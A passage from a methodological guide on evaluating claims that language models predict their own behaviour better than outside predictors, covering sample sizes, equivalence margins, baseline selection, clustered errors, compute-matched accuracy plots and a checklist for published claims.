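With $d$ at 0.29, ruling out a 3-point advantage takes about 2,000 items, and ruling out a 2-point advantage takes about 4,500. Ruling out gaps in both directions means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the counts to about 2,800 and 6,200. Amogh Singh's tables use 0.842 for the two-sided test, which gives the test only a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%, so his item counts should be about 39% higher.

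The margin should depend on how the result will be used. An overseer who would switch from an outside monitor to self-reports only for a gain of 3 points should set the margin at 3 points. Some researchers instead report the smallest margin at which their data would pass the test, as Ferrara did for reports of altered hidden states. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade text, calls such figures exclusion bounds and treats a wide one as inconclusive. The bound in the worked example is 5.8 points, and the reader still has to decide whether an advantage slightly smaller than that would matter.

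### Choosing outsiders and settings

The strongest eligible outsider sets the baseline, but choosing it by test score makes it look stronger than it is, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose ten outsiders are equally accurate and disagree with one another as often as the two predictors in the example. The top scorer will average about 1.9 points above its true accuracy, which would shrink a real self-advantage of 3 points to about 1.1.

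One remedy is to choose the outsider on separate development data and run it once on the test set. Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for their prediction methods this way, using development data to select one configuration for each method on each test and stating their claims before scoring the held-out data. Alternatively, the experimenter can test the self-report against each outsider and claim a self-advantage only if the self-report beats them all. This needs no correction for multiple tests, since each extra outsider makes the claim harder to establish.

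A claim that models have a self-advantage on at least one of several tasks needs a correction for multiple comparisons. With 20 independent tasks and no real advantage on any, one-sided tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the paper.

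The result can depend on which outsiders are included and how their scores are summarised. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen-3-32B as an outsider, two of their nine self-advantages on factual disagreements were no longer significant. With Qwen-3-32B as the target, using the best layer instead of the average over layers reduced the self-probe's lead on TriviaQA from 0.022 to 0.012 but raised it on HotpotQA from 0.015 to 0.045.

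Unequal tuning is harder to see in a published table. Researchers may search at length for the prompt that gets the best self-reports, then give the outsider a single default prompt. Both sides should get the same number of tuning attempts, on data kept separate from the final test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists tuning on the reported data among the most common and consequential mistakes. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded.

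Scoring software needs the same care. When Amogh Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Reviewers should therefore look for the share of refusals and unreadable answers from both the model and the outside baseline.

### Floors and ceilings

Two predictors that are both guessing will tie. The temperature studies by Song and colleagues ended in a tie at chance, which counts against an advantage in those models but is weak evidence about more capable ones. A hard test can also make a real advantage look small. If 800 of 1,000 items are too hard for both predictors and the self-report leads by 15 points on the other 200, the overall lead is only 3 points. The warning sign is that both scores are close to chance, or to the score from always giving the most common answer.

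A self-report can't beat an outsider by much when the outsider is already highly accurate. If the outsider is right 97% of the time, the self-report can't lead by more than 3 points. The highest achievable accuracy may also be below 100%, because the target's behaviour varies. If the target gives its usual answer 90% of the time, no predictor of a single response can be right more than about 90% of the time.

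Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much room each of their tests left for self-knowledge. Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and $c$ the noise ceiling. The share of the predictable variation that is specific to the model is then

$$1 - (r/c)^2.$$

The 4% share for exam accuracy means the average of the other models had already reached about 98% of the ceiling, so a tie on that test is weak evidence against self-knowledge. A tie is stronger evidence when the share is large, provided the model's behaviour was predictable at all.

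### Items and models that are not independent

The interval in the worked example assumes 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that the experimenter wrote 50 templates and filled each in 20 ways. If the differences in score between the two sides have a correlation of 0.1 within a template, the standard error rises by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 1.7,$$

and the interval widens to −2.7 to +8.7. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

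Resampling whole templates instead of single items corrects standard errors that would otherwise be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with its paraphrases, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

Cross-validation raises a similar problem. Ashuach and colleagues split their questions into ten parts, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, and compared scores across the ten rounds with a paired t-test. Any two rounds share eight-ninths of their training data, so the rounds aren't independent and the test's p-values are probably too small.

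Testing more questions can't make up for testing few models. NIST's announcement *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, which has a wider uncertainty interval. The same distinction applies between the models tested and models in general. The finding of no self-advantage in *Would this change your answer?* comes from one pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Testing that pair on a thousand more questions would make the estimate for the pair more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the result holds for other models.

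For a claim about models in general, each pair counts roughly as one observation. If the self-report wins in all four independent pairs, the probability of that result would be 1 in 16 if either side were equally likely to win, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. Pairs that share a model provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

### Plotting accuracy against computation

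A comparison at one compute budget can miss that the result reverses at another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting performance over a range of budgets, and tests of self-knowledge can do the same. The results should be plotted with accuracy on the vertical axis and operations per question on a logarithmic horizontal axis, with any one-off computation spread over a stated number of questions. The self-report's curve might include versions that answer immediately and versions that reason for 100 or 1,000 tokens. A separate mark should show the operations per question and accuracy of running the target.

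The outsiders' line should be drawn in steps. At each amount of compute, it shows the best score any outsider reached with that amount or less, since the definition also allows outsiders that use less. This line never falls as compute increases, although a single method's score can. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found that models allowed more tokens lost correct answers on 3% to 19% of questions.

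Outsiders should also use their compute efficiently. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that sampling a model repeatedly beats two well-known methods in which the model criticises and revises its own work, when all use the same number of tokens.

If the self-report's curve lies above the staircase only at small compute budgets, the target has a shortcut, and an overseer with more compute should use the outsider. If it lies above only at large budgets, the target may be working out its behaviour as it reasons. The mark for running the target shows whether simply running it would take less compute. Where the curves cross, researchers who claim a self-advantage have to give the range of budgets over which it holds.

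Some crossings are only noise. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's tests on 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS 20B overtook Llama-3.3-70B at the largest budget by 51% to 50%, a difference too small to be evidence of a reversal. The experimenter should run the paired test at each budget before interpreting a crossing. Answers cut off by the token limit can also distort the curves. Even with 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B hit the limit on 59.7% of those questions, and each unfinished answer counted as wrong.

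Plotting accuracy against tokens instead of operations can make two models' curves cross. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS reached 94.9%. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, so generating 4,096 tokens takes about $3.0 \times 10^{13}$ operations, compared with $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ for Llama to generate 256. Measured in operations, GPT-OSS is far more accurate for less computation, and Llama's lead at 256 tokens no longer looks like an advantage on a small budget.

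Every point on the plot should come from an actual run. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026), a paper about search software, describes an error in an earlier version of the work, which estimated the baseline's performance by drawing a straight line between its results with no repairs and with four. The line put the baseline with one repair at 25% of the possible improvement. When actually run with one repair, the baseline achieved 50.6%, and the proposed method's advantage disappeared. Accuracy often rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a straight line between two measured points tends to underestimate an outsider's score.

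### When the matching rule decides the verdict

The table shows an invented case with three outsiders, each of which meets a different limit. All four predictors answered the same 10,000 questions, so each lead is accurate to within about 1 point if the two sides disagree as often as in the worked example. Training adds negligible compute per question because the experimenter spreads it over ten million questions.

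| Predictor | Parameters | Training examples | Tokens per question | Operations per question | Accuracy | Limit it meets | Self-report's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 8 billion | 10,000 | 1,200 | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | 60% | | |
| Outsider A | 70 billion | 10,000 | 600 | $8.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 66% | Examples | −6 |
| Outsider B | 8 billion | 40,000 | 2,400 | $3.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 56% | Parameters | +4 |
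| Outsider C | 30 billion | 40,000 | 120 | $7.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 63% | Operations | −3 |

A researcher who matched only training examples would report that the outsider won, while matching only parameters would lead to a reported self-advantage. Under the equal-compute definition, outsider C's result refutes the claim of privileged access. Outsider A's win would not refute it, because A far exceeds the compute limit. Outsider B lost despite having twice the compute and four times the examples, so the target has some advantage over B.

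### Checking a published claim

A reader can judge most claims about self-knowledge with these questions:

1. What could the outsider see: text, output probabilities or activations?
2. How many operations per question did each side use, including training and labels, and over how many questions did the researchers spread the one-off costs?
3. Did the outsiders include a run of the target, a close relative and a simple probe, where the access and compute limits allow them?
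4. Did both sides answer the same items, and is there an interval for the paired difference?
5. Did the researchers choose the outsider and tune both sides equally, on separate data?
6. Are the scores clear of chance and of the ceiling?
7. Does the interval allow for shared templates, and how many models does the claim rest on?
8. If the claim is that there is no advantage, what margin did the researchers set beforehand?
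9. Can anyone download the result for each item?

A good summary puts the limits in the same sentence as the result. For the invented case above, it could read: "On 10,000 questions about its own behaviour, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 examples was 60% accurate using $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations per question, while a 30-billion-parameter outsider given only text and trained on 40,000 examples was 63% accurate using $7.2 \times 10^{12}$, a difference of −3 points (95% interval −4.1 to −1.9), with training compute spread over ten million questions."
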